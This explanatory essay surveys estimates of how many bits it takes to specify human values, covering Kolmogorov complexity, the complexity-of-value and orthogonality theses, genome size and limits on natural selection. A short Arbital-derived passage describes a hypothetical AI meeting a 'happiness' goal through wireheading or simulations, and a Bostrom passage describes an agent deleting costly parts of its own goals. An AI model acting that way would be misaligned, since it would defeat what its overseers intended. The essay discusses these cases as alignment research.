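# Estimates of the information content of human values in bits

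## What does it mean to measure human values in bits?

Estimates of the information content of human values are attempts to measure how much one would have to write down to specify what people care about. The unit is the bit, a single yes-or-no choice. Eight bits make a byte, and a million bytes make a megabyte (MB). Most people who have tried to estimate this work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people want. They are interested in the number because a long specification seems harder to get right than a short one.

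Estimates range from kilobytes to a terabyte. In a discussion of *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the "steering system" in the brainstem. At forty characters a line, every thousand lines takes 40 kilobytes. Another participant points out that a language model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its neural network) fits into 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Such a model has learned something about goodness, among much else, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit into 8 gigabytes or less. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, also on LessWrong, estimates between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes, or 100 MB to a terabyte. The upper figure corresponds to a library with a hundred well-illustrated,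 thousand-page volumes on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology. The lower figure is roughly what a parent or a zookeeper might have absorbed from books about looking after children or animals.

These estimates are of different quantities. Byrnes estimates the size of the machinery that produces reward, while the 8 gigabytes are the size of something in which goodness takes up an unknown share. The library is knowledge about how to treat human beings well, and much of it, such as which doses of strychnine kill, is not what anyone would call a value. Before comparing the figures, we need to know what a count of bits measures, and then which object it is supposed to apply to.

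### Three measures and three files

Suppose three computer files are each one million binary digits long. The first contains only zeros, the second records a million tosses of a fair coin, and the third holds the first million binary digits of pi.

By storage size the files are equal. Each takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, on a disk.

Claude Shannon introduced Shannon information in 1948 to study communication. The amount in a file depends on how likely the source was to produce that file. An outcome with probability P carries log2(1/P) bits, and the average over all of a source's outcomes is its entropy. If the files came from coin tosses, all three were equally improbable and each carries a million bits, including the zeros. But if the sender could only have sent the zeros or the digits of pi, with equal probability, either file carries one bit. More generally, a source with only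 two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complicated the messages are (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object x and then halts, on a fixed computer and with no limit on running time. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a short loop and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The first million digits of pi look like noise, but a short program can generate them from the same number. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain why in *Algorithmic Information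 Theory*. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's probabilistic measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it was unclear how to apply it to a novel. The values of the human species are more like the novel, because there is only one set of them and nobody knows a source that generates alternative humanities with known probabilities. That is why most people who ask for the size of human values have Kolmogorov complexity in mind. Shannon's measure is useful for the narrower question of how many bits it takes to single out one person's values from those of a known population. For a source whose probabilities a program can compute, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs equals its Shannon entropy up to a constant.

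### The decoder and the constant

A description is of no use without something that turns it into the thing described. The general name for that something is a decoder, and it may be a computer, a cell, a developing body or a trained model. Change the decoder and the shortest description changes length, which looks fatal to any claim that an object has a size of its own. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For a universal computer U (one that can imitate any other) and any other computer V,

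K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c depends on the two computers and not on x. The proof takes a line. Write a program on U that imitates V, place it in front of the shortest V-program for x, and U will print x; c is the length of the imitating program. If V is universal as well, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two counts never differ by more than a fixed amount. Mathematicians therefore commonly drop the label U and speak of *the* Kolmogorov complexity of a string, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains, on the understanding that it is settled only up to a constant.

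The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may matter for a single finite object. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic and add that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b is "not very meaningful". Kolmogorov was less concerned. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts that in the founding paper he held that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique for reasonable choices of language. Both views are sensible. *War and Peace* runs to some three million characters, while *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) puts the description of a bare universal computer typically at hundreds to thousands of bits. That is negligible next to a terabyte, but a specification of 1,000 bytes has only 8,000 bits, so a constant of a few thousand bits is a large part of the answer.

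The theorem also doesn't guarantee that c is small. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any string there is some machine on which that string has the lowest possible complexity. Similarly, one could build a computer that prints a full specification of human values when someone presses a certain key, and on that computer human values would take up a single byte. But the specification would be stored inside the machine, and c would be at least as large as the specification.

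The problem is obvious with that computer, but the estimates at the kilobyte end have a milder form of it. Pseudocode is decoded by a human programmer, who already knows what a face is and what it is like to be hungry. If the reader is a language model instead, moving the description to a bare computer adds at most the size of the model, which is 8 gigabytes for the model above. A hundred kilobytes of text for such a reader therefore guarantees only that a computer starting with nothing needs at most 8 gigabytes plus a hundred kilobytes. The true figure for the bare computer may be much smaller, but the invariance theorem doesn't help us find it.

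Conditional complexity makes explicit what information a bit count takes as given. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the program can also read y, whose own bits are not counted. If y is a copy of the coin-toss file, the conditional complexity of the file is only a few bits, because the program need only copy its input. But K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + c, so any bits saved by conditioning on y must be included in K(y), up to the constant c.

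The estimate of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* is meant to be conditional, covering only what must be added to a system that already has a language model and a crawl of the internet. By the strict definition, the figure is much too high, because such a crawl already contains most textbooks on medicine and parenting, or their contents, and the program would need only directions for finding them. The post comes close to conceding this when it proposes supplying a bibliography of trusted texts and a way of translating between human concepts and the machine's, instead of the texts themselves.

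### Why the figures are upper bounds

No program can compute K for every string. An online notebook that shares its title with Grünwald and Vitányi's chapter, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), gives a short proof. If a program P could return the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, a second program, V, could use P to go through all strings from the shortest upwards and print the first one whose complexity is greater than the length of V. But no program as short as V can print a string that complex, so P cannot exist.

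One can approximate K from above. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that runs all possible programs, a few steps of each at a time, and records the length of each one that prints x and is shorter than any found before. The shortest length found eventually reaches K, but in general there is no way to tell when it has. The length of any working description of x is therefore an upper bound on K, which may be far lower. For example, an ordinary compression program such as gzip finds no pattern in the file with the digits of pi and leaves it at about a million bits, though a program of a few hundred bytes can produce it.

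Lower bounds are even harder to establish. Chaitin showed that a sound formal theory cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant. So a claim that human values need at least a gigabyte has to rest on a plausibility argument.

The published upper bounds are also weaker than they sound, because an upper bound requires a working description of human values, and nobody has written one. Most of the figures are guesses about how long such a description would be. The strongest candidate for an exception is the human genome, whose size *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* takes as an upper bound. The genome does regularly produce people with human values, so it is a working description, but only when combined with a womb, a family and a planet. The post therefore adds crop genomes, the genetic code and data on the Earth's climate to the input,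 and assumes a computer fast enough to simulate whole societies.

### Four things called "values"

K applies to strings and to anything that can be encoded as one, such as a rule for ranking outcomes. The literature is imprecise about which string "human values" refers to. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that writers on alignment use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what AI should conform to. For counting bits, the most important distinctions are whose values they are and at what stage.

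Innate drives are the motivational mechanisms that the genome specifies, such as hunger, pain and responses to faces. Byrnes is concerned with these drives. Of the things "human values" could mean, only they have an information content that could conceivably be measured in kilobytes.

An adult also has learned values, such as loyalty to one football club, a horror of waste picked up from a grandmother, or a religion. These come from both innate drives and decades of experience. A commenter on *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that a short reward function (the rule that scores states or actions and so directs learning) puts no useful limit on the information content of learned values. Those values also depend on the data a mind learns from, which have a very long description.

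A third candidate is the set of values a population shares. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The shared set may well be smaller than any one member's values, since it leaves out individual attachments such as loyalty to a particular football club. A complete record of everyone's values would be much larger, although it would need to include the shared values only once.

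The last is what people would endorse on reflection, after correcting their mistakes and thinking their commitments through. It is unclear whether reflection should raise or lower the bit count. *The obliqueness thesis*, another LessWrong essay, argues that thinking tends to uncover symmetries between the things people value and to push values towards mathematically more regular forms, which have shorter descriptions. A dialogue in *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests the opposite. A programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmer discovers a further requirement that did not follow from the earlier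 ones, such as that one's friends should be real, and the specification grows.

It is also hard to say where values stop and knowledge begins. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) stresses that the two evolved together in living things, and *the obliqueness thesis* uses simple algebra to show how freely changes in one can offset changes in the other. Suppose an agent chooses the action a that maximises the sum of P(w)·U(a,w) over all possible worlds w, where P(w) is the probability it gives to world w and U(a,w) is the utility it attaches to taking action a there. If we double the probability of every rainy world, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and halve the utility of everything that happens in the rain, every term in the sum changes by the same factor, so the agent behaves exactly as before. An observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell which of the two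 agents it is, and so cannot say how many of its bits belong to beliefs and how many to values. Anyone making an estimate has to choose where to draw the line, and someone who counts knowing what a friend is as part of valuing friendship will get a far larger number than someone who treats it as background knowledge.

### Why the count matters

Much of the interest in the number goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the idea of complexity of value. LessWrong's *complexity of value* defines it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. Arbital builds it from three claims. The first is that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that attempts to compress these facts into one elegant principle fail, as when Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce them to pleasure. The third,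 which concerns tolerance for error, is that a specification with a small part missing may lose most of the value. If all this is right, programmers cannot write human values into an AI by hand. The AI has to learn them, and examples of good and bad outcomes may leave some of the necessary bits undetermined.

Arbital contrasts this with factual reasoning, which does seem to have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence. Human brains evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and people later used the same brains to work out general relativity. The thesis is that morality has no such core, so an AI that behaves well on many moral problems may still go wrong on a new kind.

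The intuitive evidence that human values have no short description is Frankena's list, whose items do not seem to reduce to one another. Arbital suggests that an AI that cared only about happiness would make a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no place for freedom. The more formal evidence is the counting argument that most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress. Arbital says that fewer than one in 1,024 such strings can be shortened to 990 bytes, which understates the argument's strength, because ten bytes are eighty bits and the share is under one in 10^23. But the argument concerns strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture. The output of a process can look patternless and still have a short source, as the digits of pi do. Arbital grants that there is no general demonstration that every proposed simplification must fail, and rests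 the case on a strong prior expectation.

The complexity of value thesis concerns descriptions that somebody could use, so it is not quite a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, although its short definition suggests that it is. Arbital allows that a Turing machine of perhaps a hundred states might pick out human value by re-running entire evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared, but excludes this case because the computation would be unrealistic and morally appalling. The machine would also need some way to recognise humanity, which takes more bits. The thesis also implies little about size. Its slogan is that Frankena's list does not fit on one page of Python code, and a page of fifty lines at forty characters holds 2,000 bytes. Byrnes's thousands of lines are already well past that. The whole published range, from kilobytes to a terabyte, is compatible with the thesis,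 so it does not help to choose between the estimates.

The complexity of human values would matter less if a sufficiently intelligent machine arrived at them unaided. According to the orthogonality thesis, it need not. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulates the thesis as the claim that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A highly intelligent system might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. This is a claim about what is possible, and *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people slide from it to the claim that such a mind is likely. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, gives a stronger version, in which creating an agent that pursues a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He gives the example that if a strange alien credibly offered a million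 dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many.

*The obliqueness thesis* restates the strong version as a claim that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goals, plus a constant. The code for an agent with human values would then be longer than the code for an equally intelligent paperclip maker by roughly the length of the code for human values. If complex goals are a burden, competition between agents for memory and computing power might favour those with simpler goals, and human values would lose ground even if nobody opposed them. Bostrom describes a related pressure within a single agent. If storing or processing part of its goals uses resources worth more to the agent than the chance of needing that part, it has a reason to delete it.

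Whether this is a concern depends heavily on the estimate. Relative to an 8-gigabyte model, 100 kilobytes of innate drives are about one part in 80,000, which is probably too little to affect competition. A terabyte would be 125 times the size of the model. The simple sum may also overstate the burden because, as *the obliqueness thesis* itself points out, values that re-use parts of a mind's existing machinery have shorter descriptions relative to that mind. An agent that has to predict people already needs a concept of friendship, so it would only have to add caring about it. Length is also only one measure of a goal's complexity. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers Kolmogorov complexity as one measure and the time and memory needed to achieve the goal as another. The two can differ enormously, since a program that plays perfect chess by trying every line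 of play to the end is short, but no computer could feasibly finish running it.

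## How much information can the human genome carry?

Every human grows from a fertilised egg, so innate drives must come from that egg. Human and mouse eggs probably differ mostly in their DNA, so the genome is the natural place to look for an upper bound on the information content of those drives. Biologists have also sequenced the genome in full, whereas no one has a complete list of human values.

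### From letters to megabytes

DNA is a long chain of nucleotides, chemical units that come in four types (A, C, G and T), so specifying one takes two bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion nucleotides on each strand. The second strand adds no information, because A always pairs with T and C with G. One copy therefore holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. Most cells have two copies, one from each parent, for a total of about 1.5 GB. *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) adds up the chromosomes and gets 1.51 GB for a woman and 1.49 GB for a man, about as much as 40 minutes of standard-definition video.

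This is storage size, which compression can reduce. The best general-purpose methods for DNA save only about 25%, which brings one copy down to roughly 580 MB. The saving is small even though repeats make up 50 to 60% of the genome, because each copy of a repeat has picked up its own mutations, and a compression program has to record them all. For example, *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) counts over a million copies of Alu, a repeat 300 nucleotides long, which make up about 11% of human DNA. The second parental copy of the genome is so similar to the first that Dynomight guesses it would compress to almost nothing, and puts both copies together at 4.6 billion bits, or 575 MB.

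Some programs compress a human genome by more than 99% by storing only its differences from a reference genome they already have. Any two people share about 99.6% of their DNA, and Dynomight estimates that one person's differences come to less than 120 million bits, or 15 MB. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) gives a figure of about 4 MB. These are conditional complexities given the reference genome. They limit how much of the difference between two people's innate drives can be genetic. But they don't measure the size of the drives that everybody has, such as hunger, because those are in the reference and add no bits. For human values in general, the relevant count is the one without a reference.

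### How much of the genome matters

The amount of DNA an animal species has is little guide to how complicated the animal is. Smith lists a lungfish with thirty times as much DNA as a human, and a pufferfish with less than a quarter as much as a zebrafish, though the two have similar numbers of genes. Much of the DNA in many species therefore probably does nothing useful for the organism. The useful share is the functional fraction, and its size depends on the definition of "functional".

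In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to map biochemical activity across the genome, announced that 80.4% of human DNA is functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed the kinds of activity that known genes show, such as producing RNA or attracting the proteins that regulate genes. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) objects that useful genes having these properties doesn't mean that everything with these properties is useful. In a system as noisy as a cell, some activity is bound to be accidental. Having an effect is also different from having a function. Certain repeated triplets of nucleotides cause Huntington's disease, but nobody thinks that is their function. *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) argues more generally that all parts of the genome have effects, but only some have functions.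 On this view, a stretch of DNA has a function only if natural selection has kept it for something it does.

Mutations happen all over the genome, but those that damage useful DNA tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Useful DNA therefore changes more slowly than useless DNA. Researchers can estimate how much of the genome is useful by comparing species and measuring how much has changed more slowly than chance would predict. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, did this with insertions and deletions in pairs of mammals. The Zoonomia project later aligned the genomes of 240 mammals and estimated that selection has preserved at least 332 million nucleotides of human DNA (Ponting 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*), about a third more than the 253 million of the earlier study. The method is rough,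 and for four other mammals it gave estimates from 239 to 367 million.

Another approach uses differences among living people, since harmful variants stay rarer than harmless ones. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates from variant frequencies that mutations are harmful in 7.7 to 9.2% of non-coding DNA, which is all but the roughly 1% that specifies proteins. Most of these mutations do only slight harm. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) reports that studies of divergence between species suggest that no more than about 15% of the genome is functional.

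At two bits per nucleotide, and counting one copy of the genome, these shares correspond to the following sizes.

| Estimate | Share of the genome | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues, pairs of mammals | 8.2% | 63 MB |
| Di and colleagues, variation among people, non-coding DNA only | 7.7–9.2% | 60–71 MB |
| Zoonomia, 240 mammals | 10.7–11.6% | 83 MB |
| Ceiling given by Galeota-Sprung and colleagues | 15% | 116 MB |
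| ENCODE in 2012, biochemical activity | 80.4% | 623 MB |

Writers report two percentages for Zoonomia's 332 million nucleotides because some divide by the 2.85 billion that the project could use and others by the full 3.1 billion.

*The extent of functionality in the human genome* (2013) questions the evolutionary test because conservation is relative. Showing that a sequence has changed slowly requires comparing it with a sequence that has no function, and researchers have largely used transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. If many of these are functional after all, the method misses a lot of functional DNA. This is a reasonable worry, but there are other benchmarks. Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic indicators of gene function*, cite studies in which much of the genome also looks no different from the positions within genes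 where any of the four letters gives the same protein. Di and colleagues compare with DNA that shows hardly any biochemical activity, which ENCODE's own criterion would count as non-functional, and still get a result below 10%.

The activity that ENCODE recorded is also a poor guide to what selection preserves. Ponting reports that 88% of 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA show no sign of conservation. Cooper and colleagues add that even random DNA sequences often yield biologically active molecules. ENCODE's later work is more modest in scope. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) lists 926,535 candidate regulatory elements (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on and off), covering 7.9% of the genome.

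The evolutionary definition is clearly better for counting bits, because we want to know whether a different sequence would have made a different person. A stretch that produces RNA whatever its letters are needs hardly any description. Even functional DNA may need less than two bits per nucleotide. Graur, in *Human genome meeting 2016* (2016), distinguishes "literal" DNA, in which the order of the letters matters, from "indifferent" DNA, in which only its presence matters. A spacer a thousand letters long takes up 2,000 bits of storage, but about ten bits are enough to record its length. In genes, a triplet of nucleotides can hold six bits, but cells translate the 64 possible triplets into just 20 amino acids and a stop signal, which take at most 4.4 bits to specify.

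Comparing distant species can also underestimate the functional genome, because it misses DNA that became useful only recently, and some of what people care about may well be recent. Rands and colleagues found that closely related species share more preserved sequence than distant ones, which suggests that non-coding DNA gains and loses functions quickly. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) compares closer relatives but finds only 5.1% of the genome in preserved stretches, probably because primates have had less time to diverge and weak selection is harder to detect. Estimates from living people would include recent functions and still come out under 10%, so the missing amount can't be very large. About 80 MB is a sensible figure for the functional genome, though it probably overstates the number of bits of information.

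### The shortest genome that would still do

Dynomight proposes a definition that avoids the word "functional". It covers every change to a human embryo's DNA, including deletions and rearrangements, that would still produce a person who looks the same and has the same abilities. If each of these genomes is compressed, the length of the shortest result is the "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" of the original. (A phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics and behaviour.) Dynomight guesses that one could remove at least 75% of the DNA but not more than 98%, and concludes that the information content is between 60 and 750 MB.

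The final step of Dynomight's calculation counts the 2 bits per nucleotide twice. It multiplies 12 billion bits by 2 bits per nucleotide and then by 2 to 25%, but the 12 billion bits are already the product of about 6 billion nucleotides and 2 bits each. Without the second doubling, the same premises give 240 million to 3 billion bits, or 30 to 375 MB. The figures for the conserved genome all fall within this range, towards the lower end. The top looks too high, since 375 MB is nearly half of one complete copy of the genome.

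The definition suits the purpose because it asks for the shortest description of the right thing, but the test is difficult. A reader commenting on the essay at Asimov Press, its publisher, points out that laboratory strains of yeast often lack genes for making spores. These strains seem normal until they run out of nutrients, when ordinary yeast makes spores. Similarly, mice that seem unaffected by the loss of a gene may have defects that nobody tested for. The problem is acute for values, because a person whose altered genome had weakened some tendency, such as grief for a dead friend, might pass every test until a friend died. Dynomight admits that nobody knows the true number.

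All these figures also cover the whole body. The 80 MB includes information for the liver, the bones and the immune system, and we can't tell from the conservation data how much of it specifies innate drives.

### Smith's narrowest point

Smith gets a much smaller number by looking at a later stage between DNA and mind. Cells copy DNA into RNA and translate much of the RNA into proteins. The proteins act on one another, on the DNA and on other chemicals in the cell, and so control the growth of the body and brain. If each stage follows from the one before it, a complete description of any stage is enough to predict the later ones, so the stage with the shortest description gives the best upper bound. Smith argues that this stage is the proteome, by which he means the network of interactions among all the chemicals in a cell. The later stages are much larger. He puts the number of synapses,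 the connections between nerve cells, at 2×10^14.

Describing what the proteins do, and leaving out their sequences, saves bits. In the simpler of Smith's two models, a cell contains 23,000 proteins, one for each gene, and 10,000 other important chemicals. The concentration of each of these 33,000 chemicals changes at a rate that depends, on average, on two of the others. Identifying those two takes log2(33,000 × 32,999 / 2), or 29 bits. Eight coefficients take another 48 bits, and describe the strength of these effects and the influence of the chemical itself and of ubiquitous substances such as water. The chemical's concentration in the fertilised egg takes 5 bits. That makes 82 bits per chemical, and 2.7 million bits in all.

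Smith's own total is 2.4 megabits, though he seems to have used natural logarithms for the network, and bits require logarithms to base 2. His second model also counts the pieces of RNA that a cell cuts out or joins together when it processes a gene's RNA, which raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and the total to 32 megabits, or 37 with the right logarithm. The difference hardly matters, because he allows for an error of a factor of three either way. Smith's own totals for the two models are equivalent to 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes.

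The assumption of two influences per chemical matters much more. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) expands ENCODE's list of candidate regulatory elements to 2.37 million, about a hundred per gene. In Smith's scheme, each extra influence takes about 27 bits, 15 to name the chemical and 12 for two coefficients. If every candidate were a real and separate influence, they would add 64 megabits, or 8 MB. If only one in ten were, they would still add 6.4 megabits, more than twice the total for the simpler model. Smith's lower figure is therefore probably too low, but an upper bound of a few megabytes still holds.

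He supports the lower figure with an argument adapted from Eric Baum, the author of a book on the nature of thought. A protein of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits to write out. In one experiment, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If proteins that do other jobs are about as rare, it takes only log2(10^11), or 37 bits, to pick out a protein that does a given job. Multiplying by the number of genes and doubling for regulation gives 1.7 megabits. Smith admits that extrapolating from a single experiment is dramatic, although the logarithm limits the error, since the estimate would only double if the true proportion were one in 10^22.

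Next, Smith asks how much of the proteome makes people intelligent, as opposed to making them animals. He takes this to be 2%, because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% similar, and divides his totals by 50. He describes the results, 6 and 81 kilobytes, as upper bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of human intelligence.

These two numbers depend almost entirely on the 2%, which measures differences in letters of DNA but which Smith applies to a network of chemical interactions. One changed letter may do nothing at all, or it may alter a protein that influences hundreds of others. Smith quotes a finding that only 29% of genes code for identical proteins in the two species. If we counted every protein that differs, however slightly, the share would be 71% and the lower figure would be 213 kilobytes instead of 6. Including insertions and deletions reduces the DNA similarity from 98% to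 96%, which doubles both results. Smith suggests that readers who regard some other animal as the unintelligent one should use that animal's similarity instead, and for the mouse he gives 70 to 90%. The two models would then give between 30 kilobytes and 1.2 MB.

Smith cross-checks his estimate against the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, but the result is inconclusive. The genomes differ by 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions and deletions. He assumes that 2% of these are in useful DNA and that each takes 10 bits to describe, which gives 8 megabits. The total falls to 4 or 2 megabits if one ignores changes outside genes or counts only those on the human side since the common ancestor. The direct count is therefore between 250 kilobytes and 1 MB, and Smith has to apply a further reduction for the proteome to bring it near his other figures. The 2%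 is a separate guess about how much of the genome is functional. With today's estimate of 10%, the count starts at 40 megabits, or 5 MB.

Even if the 2% were right, the result would be a conditional complexity, the number of bits one has to add to a chimpanzee to get human intelligence. Smith doesn't discuss what people want, and subtracting the chimpanzee is a particularly bad way to measure that. Chimpanzees also get hungry, feel pain, look after their young and compete for rank, so any innate drive that people share with them is in the 98% he excludes. For innate drives, the relevant figures in Smith's paper are the totals before the division, 300 kilobytes to 4 MB, which also cover everything else the body does.

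### Does DNA mean anything without a cell?

DNA does nothing on its own. A commenter at Asimov Press imagines a machine that takes in a DNA sequence and builds a human cell, and thinks it would take a lot of bits to describe. This is a good objection, because the genome's size is only a conditional complexity, with the cell as the decoder. If most of the information is in the decoder, 80 MB leaves out most of the total. A reply in the same discussion distinguishes the information in the DNA, the information in the physical structure of the egg and sperm, and everything else. We can consider how much the last two are likely to add.

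The laws of physics and chemistry are part of the decoder, and they would add little to its length. Calculating how a protein will fold takes a lot of computing time, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time.

The egg is a more serious candidate, because it already contains the machinery that copies DNA and makes proteins. But the genome includes the genes for that machinery, so a description of the egg can refer to them instead of listing the parts again. The machinery doesn't need many genes either. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that can copy its own DNA and make its own proteins, has a genome of 145 kilobytes. The human genome doesn't specify the egg's initial state, meaning which molecules are present, in what amounts and where. At the 5 bits per chemical in Smith's calculation, the concentrations take about 20 kilobytes in the simpler model and 260 in the larger one. This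 omits the spatial arrangement, such as the cell's membranes, and nobody has a good estimate of how much that would add. It would have to be hundreds of times larger than the list of concentrations to match the size of the functional genome.

Development also depends on constant exchange between the embryo and the mother in the womb, but the mother's body grew from a genome that differs from the reference by a few megabytes at most. She passes on microbes with their own DNA, about 1.2 MB for a bacterium such as *E. coli*, and there are many species. Still, people with quite different gut bacteria all get hungry and feel pain, so a description of what people have in common can leave out most of this detail.

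More generally, the cell seems unlikely to hold much of the information about human values, because it would need instructions specific to people, like the computer that prints human values when someone presses a key. But yeast, oak trees, mice and people all use the same basic cellular machinery and very nearly the same genetic code. The decoder does vary somewhat between species, and a lizard's DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard, though most of the difference between a lizard's egg and a human egg comes from the DNA of the mothers that made them.

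A cell turns a small genome into a very complicated body, but this process doesn't create information. Computer games that generate whole landscapes from a short number, the seed, show why. A landscape may be vast and intricate, but a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different landscapes. If a designer wants a landscape to meet a list of independent requirements that takes 100 bits to specify, such as a particular arrangement at a particular place, it is very unlikely that any seed will produce it.

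Innate drives require information in the genome. A malnourished animal, for example, burns less energy to keep warm because of a connection between two groups of cells in different parts of the brain. Chemistry doesn't make this connection any more likely than countless useless ones, such as one that gives a hungry animal goosebumps. Choosing the two groups from a thousand candidates takes about 20 bits, which natural selection must have put somewhere in the DNA. A small part of one protein, or a change in when an existing gene is active, may be enough to hold them, so they don't need a dedicated gene.

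The number of genes, about 23,000 for the whole body, limits how many separate features can be innate, even though we can't read the features off the DNA. The limit is loose because genes work in combination. Twenty genes that are each either on or off in a cell could in principle label a million cell types. The 2.37 million candidate regulatory elements also leave far more room for fine adjustment than the gene count suggests, though many of them may do nothing important. The strict limit is the total number of functional bits, about 660 million on the Zoonomia figure. An adult brain has some 300,000 synapses for each of those bits, so the genome cannot specify synapses individually. It can only supply rules for growing them and leave the rest to chance and learning.

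## How much information could natural selection have put into the genome?

The estimate of about 80 MB for the functional genome comes from counting the positions that selection has preserved. Another approach is to calculate how much selection could preserve, regardless of the genome's size. Copying errors damage DNA in every generation, and selection removes the damage only because carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer descendants. A species can lose only so many offspring this way before it dies out. If maintaining the whole genome would require losing more than that, mutation will degrade part of it, and the limit on useful information will be lower than the genome's storage capacity.

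J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, was the first to calculate a limit of this kind, though his was on the speed of evolution. According to an essay in Inference, he reasoned that a better gene can replace an older one only if carriers of the older one die more often or reproduce less, and that a species' capacity to reproduce limits how fast this can happen. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed the limit in bits and put it at about one per generation.

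### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used this reasoning to calculate a figure for the human genome. If each couple has 16 children and two survive to have children of their own, selection picks one child in eight, which gives log2(8), or 3 bits. Yudkowsky takes 1 bit per generation as typical of mammals, which corresponds to two survivors out of four young. Many mammals have more than four, but survival also depends on luck.

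The argument next uses a principle known as "one mutation, one death", which holds that each new harmful mutation eventually causes about one death, however mild its effect. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears with the first one, while a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death. An unimportant functional base therefore takes as much selection to maintain as a vital one. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8 per generation, so a genome with 10^8 functional bases gains about one harmful mutation each time it is copied to a child. Yudkowsky takes this to be the most that 1 bit of selection can remove. At 2 bits per base, 10^8 bases hold 25 MB.

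The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, commenting on the post, noted that this can be tested, because it predicts that no organism should have more than 25 MB of functional DNA. The conserved part of the human genome is over three times that size. If all 332 million of Zoonomia's preserved bases matter, a child has about 6.6 new mutations at functional positions, counting both copies of the genome. Only one child in about 770 would have none, so a couple would need some 1,500 children to have two without any. Even if half of these mutations were harmless, the couple would need about 55 children. Since people have never had families of that size, either the estimate of the conserved share is much too high or selection doesn't have to remove mutations one at a time.

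Yudkowsky's own program pointed to the second explanation. In his simulation, pairs mate at random and have four children each, and the fitter half of all the children become the next parents. By his argument, selection can maintain 10 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1 per position, but the simulated population maintained 20. Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in the discussion, rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried mutation rates from 0.03 to 0.14 in a population of 1,000 with genomes of 1,000 bits. The number of bits maintained was proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the mutation rate, and not to 1/μ. At a rate of 0.005, where the limit by Yudkowsky's argument is 200 bits, the simulated population kept 947 of its 1,000. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

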